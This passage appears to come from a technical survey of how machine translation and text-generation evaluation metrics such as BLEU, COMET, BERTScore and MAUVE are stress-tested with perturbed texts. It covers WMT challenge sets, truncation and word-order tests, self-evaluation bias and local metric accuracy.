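WMT has included challenge sets since 2021, now in three rounds. First, research teams called Breakers write examples they expect metrics to fail on. Metric developers, called Builders, then score these examples together with the ordinary test data. Finally, the Breakers analyse the scores. This separation makes it harder to tune a metric to a new set in advance, but a public set loses this protection over time. WMT26 kept the three rounds and also invited sets that test whether a system can mark the errors in a translation or recognise an error-free one. WMT still lists ACES as an example for new Breakers.

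### Metrics of 2025 on newer challenge sets

The COMET and COMET-QE models in DEMETR date from 2021, and the accuracies in the table above describe the state of the field in 2022. In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues received four new challenge sets, and each revealed weaknesses in more recent metrics.

CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Its makers used language models to vary the continuation's length and closeness to the topic. Reference-free metrics, including COMETKiwi and MetricX, which Google trained on human ratings, often gave these translations high scores. The added text is a larger version of DEMETR's perturbation that adds a plausible word, and a translation system built on a language model might well produce similar errors.

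GAMBIT+ is an invariance test. It takes texts that mention an occupation without giving the person's gender and pairs a masculine translation with a feminine one. Both are correct, so their scores should be nearly equal. The set has more than 8,500 source texts for each of 33 language pairs. All ten metrics tested gave significantly different scores to the two versions. After normalisation, the average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT, a metric based on a language model, but under 4% for the variants of Polycand. Most metrics favoured the masculine version overall, but they often favoured the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. DEMETR could not have revealed this bias because its gender tests are all directional.

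MSLC25 tests unusual cases such as empty translations and text in the wrong language, and some metrics gave the empty translations unexpected scores. If a metric scores empty text too high, the denominator of its sensitivity ratio is smaller, so the metric looks more sensitive to every error.

The SSA-MTE challenge set uses human ratings rather than damaged texts, with about 12,800 ratings of translations for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics correlated below 0.4 with the ratings, and around 0.1 for Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The character-based metric chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric submitted. Minimal pairs could help with such languages, but someone who knows the language well would still need to check them.

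Recognising severity also remained difficult in 2025. In another part of the same round, systems had to mark the errors in a translation and label each as minor or major. Lavie and colleagues compared the marked characters with those marked by human annotators, giving half credit for the right place with the wrong severity. On the main measure, an F1 score, the best system averaged 13.5%. On the 14 language pairs with a second set of human annotations, that set scored 47.5% against the first. The score combines finding an error with grading it, so it does not isolate severity. But the human result shows that people differ a great deal over where the errors are and how bad they are, so any fixed set of grades is a simplification.

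### Classical Chinese, 2026

The closest recent successor to DEMETR is *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which bases its perturbations on errors in real output. Three experts reviewed several language models' translations of 150 passages and identified eight types of error that matter to scholars, such as turning a duke into a king. The study also includes three kinds of harmless variation, such as adding the Chinese characters after a person's name.

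Rules and language models produced the changes, and two of the researchers checked a sample of at least 100 pairs for each type. They agreed on only 67% of these pairs. Quinjica and colleagues kept the pairs that clearly contained only the intended change, which left 1,031 with an error and 334 with a harmless variation.

They found scaling by an empty translation unreliable, so they standardised each metric's score drops. The table shows the resulting estimates, in standard deviations, for three metrics that had both the source and a reference. GEMBA is an LLM judge that prompts a GPT model for a score.

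| Change | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.87 |
| Wrong pronoun | +0.04 | +1.13 | +0.34 |
| Wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Wrong title or rank | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Output in modern Chinese | +2.08 | −1.27 | +1.06 |
| Harmless: characters added after a name | −0.49 | −0.31 | −0.73 |
| Harmless: sentences divided differently | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

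Standardising normally subtracts the average drop, so a negative value would mean only that the score fell by less than average. Quinjica and colleagues instead read it as a sign that the metric scored the changed version at least as high as the original, and they conclude that no metric reliably detects a wrong tense or title. The chrF estimates fit the usual meaning better. Output in modern Chinese, which shares almost no characters with an English reference, has a value of +2.55, and every other change has a negative value, as expected if one huge drop had pulled up the average. This weakens the evidence that metrics prefer the wrong tense or title.

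Comparisons within one column are safer, because subtracting the same average from every value leaves the differences unchanged. COMET-22 deducted about as much for a wrong title as for the harmless addition of Chinese characters. MetricX-24 and GEMBA deducted more for the wrong title than for the added characters, so they separated the error from the harmless change better.

MetricX-24 was the most sensitive to errors overall, and Quinjica and colleagues suggest that the large amount of synthetic data in its training helped. If so, a good result on artificial errors may partly reflect training on similar ones. However, the metric lowered its score less for output in modern Chinese instead of English than for either harmless variation in the table, even though an English reader could not use such a translation.

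## Stress tests on clean and damaged sets of text

DEMETR checks a metric one sentence at a time, but developers usually run two systems on the same few hundred inputs and compare their average scores. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested metrics at this level by damaging a whole set of good texts in one way and checking whether the average score fell. The study covers translation, summarisation and open-ended generation, in which a model freely continues a text.

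### Scoring one human text against another

For translation, the test needs two human translations, A and B, of every source sentence. The tester first scores the A translations, using the B translations as references. The average is the base score, which should be high because both translations are human. The tester then damages every A translation in the same way, for example by removing articles, and scores the damaged set against the B translations. The metric fails if the new average is not lower than the base score.

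Using two different human texts avoids a flaw in some earlier studies, where the intact text was also the reference and so automatically got full marks. He et al. took the same precaution with MAUVE, which compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human ones.

Few datasets have two human versions of each text. For single sentences, He and colleagues used 1,000 German sentences from WMT's 2021 data, each with two English translations. For longer texts, they used 100 paragraphs from Chinese–English TED talks, each about seven sentences long, and two graduate students wrote the second translation. For summaries, they used 100 news articles, with the summary supplied with each article as the clean text and ten other human summaries as references.

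### The noise ratio

In the graded version of the test, the average score has to fall every time the tester increases the damage, as in Koch and colleagues' deletion tests. He and colleagues measured the amount of damage with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If H is the set of clean texts and h' is the damaged version of a text h, the noise ratio is

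(1/|H|) Σ Levenshtein(h', h) / length(h),

where the sum runs over all texts in H.

The sentence "The ferry leaves from the old harbour at noon" has nine words. Cutting "at noon" takes two deletions, so the noise ratio is 2/9, or 0.22. Replacing "noon" with "midnight" takes one substitution and gives 0.11, although the wrong time would do a passenger more harm than a missing one. The ratio measures how much of the text has changed, and He and colleagues call it a crude proxy. The graded test mostly avoids this problem because it compares different amounts of the same kind of damage. Cutting 20% of a text removes everything that cutting 10% removes, and more.

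The main tests use ten kinds of damage to fluency and eight to consistency, which covers logical order and agreement with the source. Metrics passed most of them. A separate repetition test shows what the graded version adds. He et al. appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of each translation's last four tokens (words or pieces of words). BLEURT's average fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten copies, then rose to 0.683 with twenty and 0.689 with thirty. BLEURT therefore passes the simple test at every level but fails the graded one. A reader might find ten and thirty copies equally bad, but would probably not find thirty better.

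### Truncated summaries

Truncation removes a share of the words from the end of each text. It usually leaves a broken sentence and loses information, so the damaged version is almost certainly worse. Yet BERTScore, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test on summaries. Most versions of BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another, failed it too. The overall score of UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, also failed. The reference-free metrics COMET-QE and PRISM-QE failed truncation tests as well.

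BERTScore fails because of how its F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the average similarity between each word of the output and the closest word in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the closest word in the output. When He and colleagues truncated the summaries, recall fell, as it should, but precision rose, so F1 did not fall steadily. They conjecture that different summaries of one article tend to begin alike and diverge later, so truncation removes mainly the words that match badly.

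The same thing can happen with simple word overlap. Suppose a summary and its reference have 20 words each and share ten, but only two of those ten are among the summary's last eight words.

| Summary | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last eight words removed | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The summary has lost 40% of its words, but F1 is unchanged. More generally, let T be the combined length of the summary and the reference in words, and m the number of words they share. If a cut removes k words, j of them shared, F1 goes from 2m/T to 2(m − j)/(T − k). F1 falls only if j/k is greater than m/T, that is, if the fraction of removed words that are shared is more than half the original F1.

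Cutting words from a summary lowers its ROUGE-L F1 score only if the share of removed words that belonged to the matching sequence is more than half that score. This threshold is low when the two texts have little in common. The clean summaries had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.286, and for a summary with that score, the threshold is about one in seven.

All metrics passed the truncation test on the WMT sentences. He et al. believe this is because the two human translations of a sentence are often nearly identical there. With an F1 of 0.9, for instance, a cut lowers the score if more than 45% of the removed words have a match in the reference, and in two nearly identical sentences most of them do. A metric can therefore pass on one dataset and fail the same test on another, depending on how much the clean texts resemble their references, so a pass on translations is weak evidence that it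 will pass on summaries.

He and colleagues advise users to either report precision, recall and F1 together or give recall more weight. Recall alone can favor longer text, which has more chances to match the reference. When they submitted the whole news article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while its F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065.

Whether a metric should score a copied article lower as a summary depends on what the metric is supposed to measure. UniEval rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and its overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.920 for the copies. He et al. concede that copying does not, strictly speaking, harm any of these four qualities. The copy is a bad summary because it is far too long, but UniEval does not rate length. This explanation does not apply to translation, where COMET-QE gave the untranslated German source text a higher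 average score (0.126) than the human translations (0.114).

### Random common phrases

Open-ended generation has no single source or reference to compare with, so researchers sometimes use a language model's perplexity, which measures how hard the text is to predict. For a text of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A predictable text has a low perplexity. He and colleagues put a minus sign in front so that, as with the other metrics, higher is better.

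They then collected the most frequent four-token phrases in Wikipedia articles, such as "in the middle of", and joined them at random into texts of 256 tokens. These texts are nonsense, so it is clear without human ratings that they are worse than real paragraphs. With GPT-2, a language model from 2019, real paragraphs scored −25.6. Texts made from the ten most common phrases scored higher, at −4.5, as did those made from the hundred most common, at −18.2.

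The probabilities of the individual tokens explain this result. The first word of each phrase is hard to predict, but after "in the middle", the word "of" is almost certain. A random string of such phrases contains many of these easily predicted words, and perplexity averages over all the tokens. He and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's reliance on nearby words. Shorter phrases contain fewer easily predicted words, and when the strings were built from the hundred most common three-token phrases, the score dropped to −27.4, slightly below that of real text.

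No system is likely to write such strings, so the test has little to do with everyday errors. But language models are known to get stuck repeating themselves, which is a similar but more realistic fault, and appending thirty copies of a paragraph's last four tokens raised the GPT-2 score from −21.8 to −8.1. A simple count of repeated phrases detects both kinds of text, and He and colleagues recommend reporting one alongside perplexity. None of the translation and summarisation metrics had trouble with the random phrases, probably because they compare the output with a source or a reference.

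He and colleagues also found that UniEval could give worthless text a high score, although ROUGE-L scored the same text far below a real summary.

### Metrics that share a model with the system

A metric built on a language model may favour text from the same model, a tendency He and colleagues call self-evaluation bias. To test for it, they fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had each continue the same kind of prompt. They then scored the continuations with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family. The scores are again negative perplexities.

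| Scoring model | Text by GPT-2 small | Text by GPT-2 medium | Text by GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −21.1 | −24.4 | −24.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | −23.2 | −17.5 | −19.1 |
| GPT-2 large | −22.9 | −18.6 | −15.0 |
| OPT-2.7b | −24.2 | −19.1 | −17.2 |

Each GPT-2 model gave its best score to text from its own further-trained version. He and colleagues count this as an error for the small and medium models, because larger models are generally thought to write better text. That expectation is much weaker than the ones behind the other tests, because nobody damaged the text or rated the continuations. The main support for the expected order is that OPT-2.7b ranked the texts the same way, but its score is also a perplexity and may share faults with the others. GPT-2 large could be as biased as the small model, but the test cannot detect this because GPT-2 large's own text is also expected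 to score best.

A second experiment needs neither human ratings nor an expected order based on model size. He and colleagues trained two families of models, BART and T5, to summarise news and used both as scoring models for BARTScore. With BART-large as the scoring model, BART-large's summaries scored −0.278 and T5-base's −0.389. With T5-base as the scoring model, the scores were −0.344 and −0.226, which reverses the order, so at least one of the two rankings is wrong.

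The bias was smaller in a version of BARTScore that compares the output with a reference. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth show more generally that scoring without a reference is equivalent to using one text generator to evaluate another. They conclude that such metrics should not be used to measure progress in translation or summarisation.

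A related bias appears when developers tune a system to a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic metrics because the human ratings were not ready, warns that its ranking may favour systems that use such metrics to choose among candidate translations. Lavie and colleagues later measured the effect on the metrics by repeating their evaluation with only the translation systems that had probably not been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with people on the ranking of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed.

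### BLEU's clean pass

The number of stress tests a metric passes does not measure its quality. BLEU passed all the translation tests, but it came 19th when *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 metrics with ratings by professional translators and trained annotators. A version of COMET-QE came 11th, although COMET-QE had failed several of the stress tests, including the one with untranslated German.

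The two evaluations measure different abilities, so their results are compatible. All the stress tests are directional, and BLEU does well on them because damage breaks up word sequences that match the reference. But correct synonyms and harmless changes of word order also break up these sequences. Only an invariance test would show this, and the study contains none. The outputs of real systems differ in many such harmless ways, so a metric that penalises these differences will often pick the wrong system.

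Another difference is that a stress test doesn't account for how often an error occurs. A metric that scores untranslated text highly has a serious fault, but it won't affect a comparison between systems that always translate. Small errors in judging ordinary word choice, however, can affect every sentence. A count of passed tests gives these two faults equal weight, or even omits the second.

He and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They present stress tests as a complement to comparisons with human ratings and say that a failure means only that the metric needs improvement on that point. They suggest that users combine metrics with different blind spots. In such a combination, BLEU can serve as a check on a stronger metric even if it should not decide the ranking.

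Their experiments with MAUVE show that stress tests and human ratings can also agree. The default version, which represents texts with GPT-2, barely responded to errors at the start or in the middle of a text. A version based on ELECTRA passed the tests and had the highest correlation with human judgements of how sensible the texts were (0.976, against 0.881 for the default). A third version, based on RoBERTa, was better than the default at detecting errors in those positions, but it had a slightly lower correlation with judgements of how human-like the texts were (0.929 against 0.952). The differences are small. With only eight text generators to rank, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.976.

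BLEU did poorly in 2022 but beat COMET-22 in the 2025 round, where Lavie and colleagues found average agreement with people of 0.657 for BLEU and 0.624 for COMET-22. This is partly because of the tuning described above. When they left out the tuned systems, the two metrics ranked systems about equally well, at 0.769 and 0.770. BLEU also depended heavily on good references. Its agreement with people was 0.151 lower for language pairs where the human reference had been rated rather poorly, while GPT-4.1's was 0.030 lower. The tests by He and colleagues could not have revealed this weakness, because they assume that both human texts are good.

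### How an average can hide failures

A metric can pass on the average of a set while failing on most of the pairs in it. Suppose a perturbation lowers the score by 0.20 for three texts out of ten and raises it by 0.02 for the other seven. The average changes by

(3 × (−0.20) + 7 × 0.02)/10 = −0.046,

so the metric passes the set-level test. Its pairwise accuracy is only 30%.

Ties, where the damage leaves a sentence's score unchanged, have a similar effect. They explain how BLEU could do well here and badly on DEMETR, which counts every tie as a failure. In an average over 1,000 sentences, ties only make the drop smaller, and lower scores on a few sentences are enough for the metric to pass.

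In an experiment with BERTScore, He and colleagues wrote a program that searched for harmful changes to single translations that the metric would not penalise. Among others, it found "seven" changed to "eight" and "He" changed to "They", which both slightly raised the score. The researchers then tried to turn these changes into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied the rules to the whole dataset. The weakness no longer showed, because the changes went unpenalised in only some of the sentences.

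The appropriate level depends on how people will use the metric. A developer comparing two systems over a large test set can accept many wrong scores if they cancel out, but someone choosing the best of several translations of one contract needs the individual scores to be right. A few label errors also do less harm in set-level tests than in pairwise ones. In one of the 18 kinds of damage, a language model replaces words one at a time, which may not make the text worse. The average score should still fall if a few of the new words are just as good. On the WMT sentences, only COMET-QE failed this test. For example, it gave a higher score after "A security service monitors the curfew" had become "The security force enforced the laws".

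### Exaggerated errors and newer metrics

He and colleagues describe their damage as an exaggeration of the errors that people and machines make. Exaggerating the errors makes it safer to label the damaged text as worse, but it also makes passing a test less informative, because a metric that detects when a fifth of a text is missing may not detect a missing clause. They also acknowledge that synthetic errors cover real ones poorly, that they damaged only English texts, and that a metric could pass every test and still have blind spots. Many of the tests came from studying how a particular metric works, so a new metric with a different design may have faults that none of them would reveal.

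Several of the metrics have since been revised or replaced. Unbabel, the company behind COMET, trained the 2022 version on more data and more language pairs than the 2020 one and scaled its scores from 0 to 1. COMETKiwi replaced COMET-QE as the reference-free version, but text in the wrong form remained a problem. Some systems in the 2025 round translated into Serbian in the Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that people had rated as complete failures. For Serbian, COMETKiwi reached an F1 score of 55%, GPT-4.1 74% and a second human annotator 86%.

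BERTScore and BLEU are still used in much the same form. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) includes both as baselines, alongside LLM judges and XCOMET, a later COMET metric. For BERTScore it uses F1, the version that failed the truncation test on summaries. Good translations of a pun can differ widely in wording, so the low overlap that hid missing text in summaries may well occur in pun translation too.

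## Scrambled word order and sentence order

Reordering the words or sentences of a text is one of the easiest perturbations to program. A rule can swap two neighbouring words, shuffle a short span or a whole sentence, or switch sentences within a paragraph. All the original words remain, so any change in the score must come from the metric's sensitivity to order, which some metrics lack entirely.

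### Metrics that ignore order by definition

The sentence "Our train was late because snow had blocked both tracks" has ten words and nine bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive words. Swapping the fifth and sixth words gives "Our train was late snow because had blocked both tracks". With the original as the reference, all ten words still match, but three bigrams are gone: "late because", "because snow" and "snow had".

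| Change | Unigram F1 | Bigram F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| "late" replaced by "early" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| All words in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference. After the swap, this mean is (1 × 6/9 × 4/8 × 2/7)^(1/4), or 0.56.

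The reversed sentence is unreadable but gets a perfect unigram F1 score. The same is true of ROUGE-1, the ROUGE variant that counts single words, because reordering changes neither the number of shared words nor the length of the output. ROUGE-1 therefore gives the original and the reordered version the same score on every swap and shuffle, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly zero. This follows from the definition of ROUGE-1, so no experiment is needed to show it.

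DEMETR contains similar cases. In Karpinska and colleagues' detailed results, ROUGE-2, the bigram version, had an accuracy of 0.0% on lowercased sentences, missing final punctuation and added punctuation. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, also had 0.0% on lowercased sentences. Exact zeros over about 1,000 pairs strongly suggest that the code discards such details before counting. This may be intended, since capitals hardly matter in a speech transcript, but the zeros still lower a metric's overall accuracy. ROUGE-2's overall figure of 66.6% would be more than ten points higher without the typographical changes it ignores.

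### Swaps and shuffles in DEMETR

DEMETR includes a swap of two neighbouring words, which counts as a minor error, and a complete shuffle, which is one of the baselines. The table gives the pairwise accuracy (%) of 11 of the 14 metrics. CER is like TER but counts character edits.

| Metric | Two neighbours swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 62.9 | 99.1 |
| BLEU | 72.9 | 100 |
| CER | 74.2 | 96.9 |
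| ROUGE-2 | 76.8 | 99.9 |
| BARTScore | 78.6 | 100 |
| chrF | 82.2 | 100 |
| COMET-QE | 97.8 | 100 |
| COMET | 98.4 | 100 |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.5 | 100 |
| BERTScore | 98.6 | 100 |
| PRISM-QE | 99.3 | 100 |

BLEU and ROUGE-2 missed about a quarter of the swaps, even though the swap in the late train example broke three bigrams. As with antonyms, the cause is a reference worded differently from the output. The machine translation about Haiti's electoral council says "recommended the resignation of the former CEP", while the reference has "recommended the prior CEP's resignation". Swapping "resignation" and "of" produces "recommended the of resignation the former CEP". The reference contains none of the three broken bigrams and none of the three new ones, so BLEU and ROUGE-2 stay the same.

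The complete shuffle is too easy a test to distinguish between these metrics, though ROUGE-1 would still score zero on it. It does help explain COMET-QE's results. COMET-QE always scored the original higher than the shuffled version but did little better than chance on unrelated translations, so it evidently reacted much more to badly formed English than to a mismatch with the source.

COMET-QE also reacted too strongly to small changes in word order. Its sensitivity ratio, which compares a drop in score with the drop for an empty translation, was 0.41 for swapped neighbouring words but only 0.16 for a negated sentence or a wrong name. BLEU has the same imbalance in the train example, where the swap lowers the score by 0.44 and the wrong word "early" lowers it by 0.34. Readers can immediately correct "imported this into country", but they may not notice a negation or a wrong name.

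### Learned metrics on scrambled news articles

Learned metrics did better on word order in DEMETR than might have been expected. *Out of Order* (Pham et al., 2021) found that masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words, can be insensitive to shuffled words. He et al. list this insensitivity among the flaws that a metric might inherit from the model it is built on.

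BERTScore is especially vulnerable to scrambled word order because it matches similar words regardless of their position. If its word vectors did not depend on context or position, it would give the original and the swapped sentence the same score every time, as ROUGE-1 does. BERTScore therefore responds to word order only because the underlying model changes a word's vector when its context or position changes. The 98.6% in DEMETR shows that the vectors do change, but not by how much.

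Koch and colleagues measured how far scores fell as they scrambled the word order. They swapped increasing numbers of random word pairs in English news articles, until the order was essentially random, and compared each version with the original. BLEU fell steadily to almost zero. BERTScore and MoverScore stayed above 0.2, and the two trained metrics, BLEURT and NUBIA, stayed above 0.4. The most sensitive metric was a version of Mark-Evaluate, which adapts methods for estimating population size. It scored 0.47 at the lowest level of swapping and 0.01 at the highest.

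Koch and colleagues call the behaviour of BLEURT and NUBIA alarming, which seems too strong for word order alone, because both scores fell a long way. BLEURT fell further, to 0.14, when almost all the words were missing. But it is reasonable for a metric to score a scrambled article higher than a handful of leftover words, because the scrambled article still shows what it is about and the leftover words may not. Mark-Evaluate's sharp fall at the lowest level could equally be too large.

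BERT's indifference to order is a weak guide to today's LLM judges, which run on much stronger language models.

### A scrambled span at the start, middle or end

The effect of scrambling words can also depend on where in the text they are. He et al. tested this with MAUVE by shuffling ten consecutive tokens at the start, middle or end of Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, so that about 4% of the text was affected. MAUVE uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, and the table shows how the shuffling changed its score with three such models.

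| Position of the shuffled span | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.7% | −64.7% | −95.5% |
| Middle | −1.8% | −37.8% | −83.1% |
| End | −97.9% | −75.0% | −95.7% |

With the default model, GPT-2, the score fell in all three positions, so the metric passes under the simple rule for sets of texts. He et al. still count this as a blind spot, because they expected a significant drop for such obvious damage. Replacing the span with random tokens gave a similar result. At the start of the text, this lowered the GPT-2 score from 0.961 to 0.949, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of 0.016 across five runs.

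Their explanation is that MAUVE builds the vector only from the model's representation of the last token. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and at each token it attends mostly to the tokens just before it. Damage near the end therefore changes the last token's vector a lot, while damage 200 tokens earlier barely affects it. RoBERTa instead attends heavily to certain positions throughout the text, whichever token it is processing.

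The attention patterns fit the scores well, except at the first token. He et al. mention that both models also direct much of their attention there, yet damage to the opening barely affected the GPT-2 version. The amount of attention a token receives is therefore an imperfect measure of how much information it passes on. Repeating the test with a vector built from all the tokens would check the explanation more directly.

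MAUVE measures how closely two sets of texts resemble each other, so the 97.9% drop in its score does not mean that a paragraph with ten scrambled tokens at the end has lost nearly all its value. Every text in one set had the same fault in the same place, which makes the sets easy to tell apart even if each text is still mostly readable.

### Switched sentences

Switching sentences leaves each sentence intact and damages only the connections between them. For translation, He and colleagues switched several random pairs of sentences in each paragraph from TED talks. For MAUVE, they used Wikipedia paragraphs and left the last sentence in place, so that the GPT-2 version could not pass the test merely by being sensitive to a new ending.

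MAUVE failed the sentence-order test with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The RoBERTa failure is more informative because that version had reacted strongly to ten scrambled tokens. Unlike scrambling tokens, reordering sentences leaves each sentence grammatical. He and colleagues suggest using the RoBERTa version together with GPT-2's perplexity. The ELECTRA version passed, which they attribute to that model's training in distinguishing original words from replaced ones.

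Among the metrics for translation and summarisation, only the recall version of BARTScore failed. BLEU passed, but switching sentences changes few of the word sequences it counts. Suppose a paragraph has seven sentences of 20 words, no word occurs twice, and the paragraph is its own reference. Switching the second and fifth sentences breaks four of its 139 bigrams, all at the boundaries between sentences, so bigram F1 falls only to 0.97. The longer word sequences that BLEU counts also break only if they cross one of these boundaries. Longer sentences would make the drop smaller still. ROUGE-L, which also passed, falls much further, to 0.71, because the longest sequence still in the original order consists of five of the seven sentences.

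### Swaps that do no harm

All these tests assume that the new order is worse. This is often false for English adverbs. Moving the adverb can turn "She only eats fish" into "She eats only fish", which many editors would prefer. Lists can also cause label errors. Swapping random pairs of words, as in the news experiment, can turn "bread and cheese" into the equally good "cheese and bread", although swapping neighbouring words would produce "and bread cheese" or "bread cheese and", which are both wrong.

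Many languages have far freer word order than English. In Latin, "Puella rosam amat" and "Rosam puella amat" both mean that the girl loves the rose, because the endings show who loves what. Czech, Polish, Russian and Hindi also allow much reordering, although it may change the emphasis. DEMETR largely avoids the problem because its translations are all into English. The same swap rule applied to Czech output would label many more correct sentences as damaged.

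Sentences can be interchangeable too. A paragraph that lists a village's school, church and railway station may read just as well in another order, and Wikipedia has many such paragraphs. Stories and arguments are safer choices for this test because they usually depend on the order of their sentences.

Swapping neighbouring words can also do more harm than its grade implies. DEMETR grades these swaps as minor, but swapping "not" and "really" in "I am not really worried" gives "I am really not worried", which is grammatical and means something different. Swapping the first two words of "This is the tenth time" turns a statement into a question, a change that DEMETR lists as a separate perturbation and grades as major.

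Karpinska and colleagues do not say how often a random swap leaves an acceptable sentence, but their example suggests that this is rare in English. The sentence about goods imported from Central America has 21 words, so there are 20 ways to swap two neighbouring words. Only one of these swaps, which changes "goods imported" to "imported goods", comes close to producing an acceptable sentence.

The accuracies in DEMETR allow another rough estimate of the share of swaps that are harmless. If that share is e, and an otherwise perfect metric scores either version of the harmless pairs higher equally often, its accuracy would be 1 − e/2. By this formula, e would be 1.4% based on PRISM-QE's accuracy of 99.3%, and 2.8% based on BERTScore's 98.6%. The true share could be higher, because both metrics probably score the more usual order higher even when the other one is also correct.

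People could read the swapped sentences to check them, as Karpinska and colleagues did for most of their other changes in DEMETR, where a program alone made the swaps. Restricting the rule to pairs that English never reverses, such as an article and its noun ("harbour the"), would take less work but make the test narrower. A tester could also discard every swap for which a language model rates the new order nearly as probable as the old one. This would remove many harmless swaps, but it would favour metrics built on similar models, since the remaining swaps are the ones such models already detect easily. For switched sentences, the tester can look for words that depend on what came before. Moving "She resigned a week later" ahead of the sentence that introduces the minister clearly damages the text, and a program can find many such cases by searching for pronouns.

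## Local metric accuracy, where perturbations replace human preferences

A metric that works well on one system's translations may work badly on another's. Developers usually care about one system or a few similar ones, but they rarely have human ratings of those systems' outputs. Deviyani and Diaz therefore used degraded pairs to measure a metric's accuracy separately for each system, speaker or level of quality.

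### Accuracy within one context

Deviyani and Diaz call any meaningful subset of the evaluation data a context. Let X be the set of inputs in a context, for instance the sentences that one system translated. For each input x, let Q(x) be the set of degraded pairs made from the outputs for x. The metric's accuracy on x is

Acc(x) = (1/|Q(x)|) Σ 1[μ(x, y) > μ(x, y')],

where the sum runs over the pairs in Q(x), and 1[…] is 1 if the metric scores the original strictly higher and 0 otherwise. The local metric accuracy is the average over all inputs in the context:

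Acc = (1/|X|) Σ Acc(x).

Local metric accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy, restricted to one context and with every input weighted equally. Deviyani and Diaz use three imaginary metrics in three contexts to show why the restriction matters.

| Accuracy in | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
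| All contexts (global) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metrics A and B have the same global accuracy, but B is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which context to expect. C has the worst global accuracy but is the best metric in context Z. Global accuracy also depends on how much data comes from each context. If half the data came from Z and a quarter from each of the other two contexts, A and C would both have a global accuracy of 0.6.

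### Translations, transcripts and film recommendations

The study covers three tasks. For translation, Deviyani and Diaz used more than 150,000 outputs from 62 systems submitted to WMT up to 2022. The systems translated from English into German and Russian, and from Chinese into English. They tested 14 metrics on these outputs, including BLEU, BERTScore and COMET. For speech recognition, they tested five metrics on more than 33,000 audiobook transcripts produced by six systems.

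The third task is ranking, where a system orders items by a user's expected interest. The data are lists of 100 films from 21 recommendation algorithms previously compared in *On the Robustness and Discriminative Power of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Valcarce, Bellogín and colleagues, 2018). Ranking metrics score the lists against films the user is known to have liked. For example, precision at 5 is the share of the first five films that the user liked.

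The translation task has nine perturbations. Eight are rules that remove, insert or swap words, replace a word with a synonym, replace a pronoun or a name, or add or remove a negation. The ninth is an edit by a language model. The perturbations for transcripts are removals, insertions, swaps, model edits and phonetic substitutions, such as "sed" for "said". Ranked lists have only one perturbation, which swaps several items.

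Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, edits the texts. It receives the source, the reference and the system's output, with instructions to make the output slightly worse by adding minor, typical errors. In one of the paper's examples, a German sentence about a documentary, the model misspelt "prämierten" (award-winning) as "premierten" and replaced "durch" with "von" before a name. Both "durch" and "von" mean "by" here, but the reference has "von" before the same name. If we ignore punctuation, these two edits raise BLEU from 0.17 to 0.21, because "von" extends a run of words that matches the reference, while "prämierten" didn't match the reference even when spelt correctly. Showing the model the reference may make such edits more likely.

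### Why each output receives four perturbations

Some perturbations favour or penalise a metric because of how the metric works. Deviyani and Diaz illustrate this with a useless metric that scores a text by its length. Its accuracy is 1 on removals, which always shorten the text, and 0 on both insertions, which lengthen it, and swaps, which leave its length unchanged. A test with only removals would make this metric look perfect, while an equal mixture of all three gives it an accuracy of 0.33. ROUGE-1, a real metric, has a similar problem because it can't detect swaps.

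Deviyani and Diaz applied four randomly chosen perturbations to each translation and transcript, one at a time, so that no single perturbation would decide the result. This gives four pairs per output. To test this, they drew up to ten combinations of each size from one to eight perturbations and computed each metric's accuracy on every combination. For metrics such as BLEURT and ROUGE-1, accuracy varied less among larger combinations.

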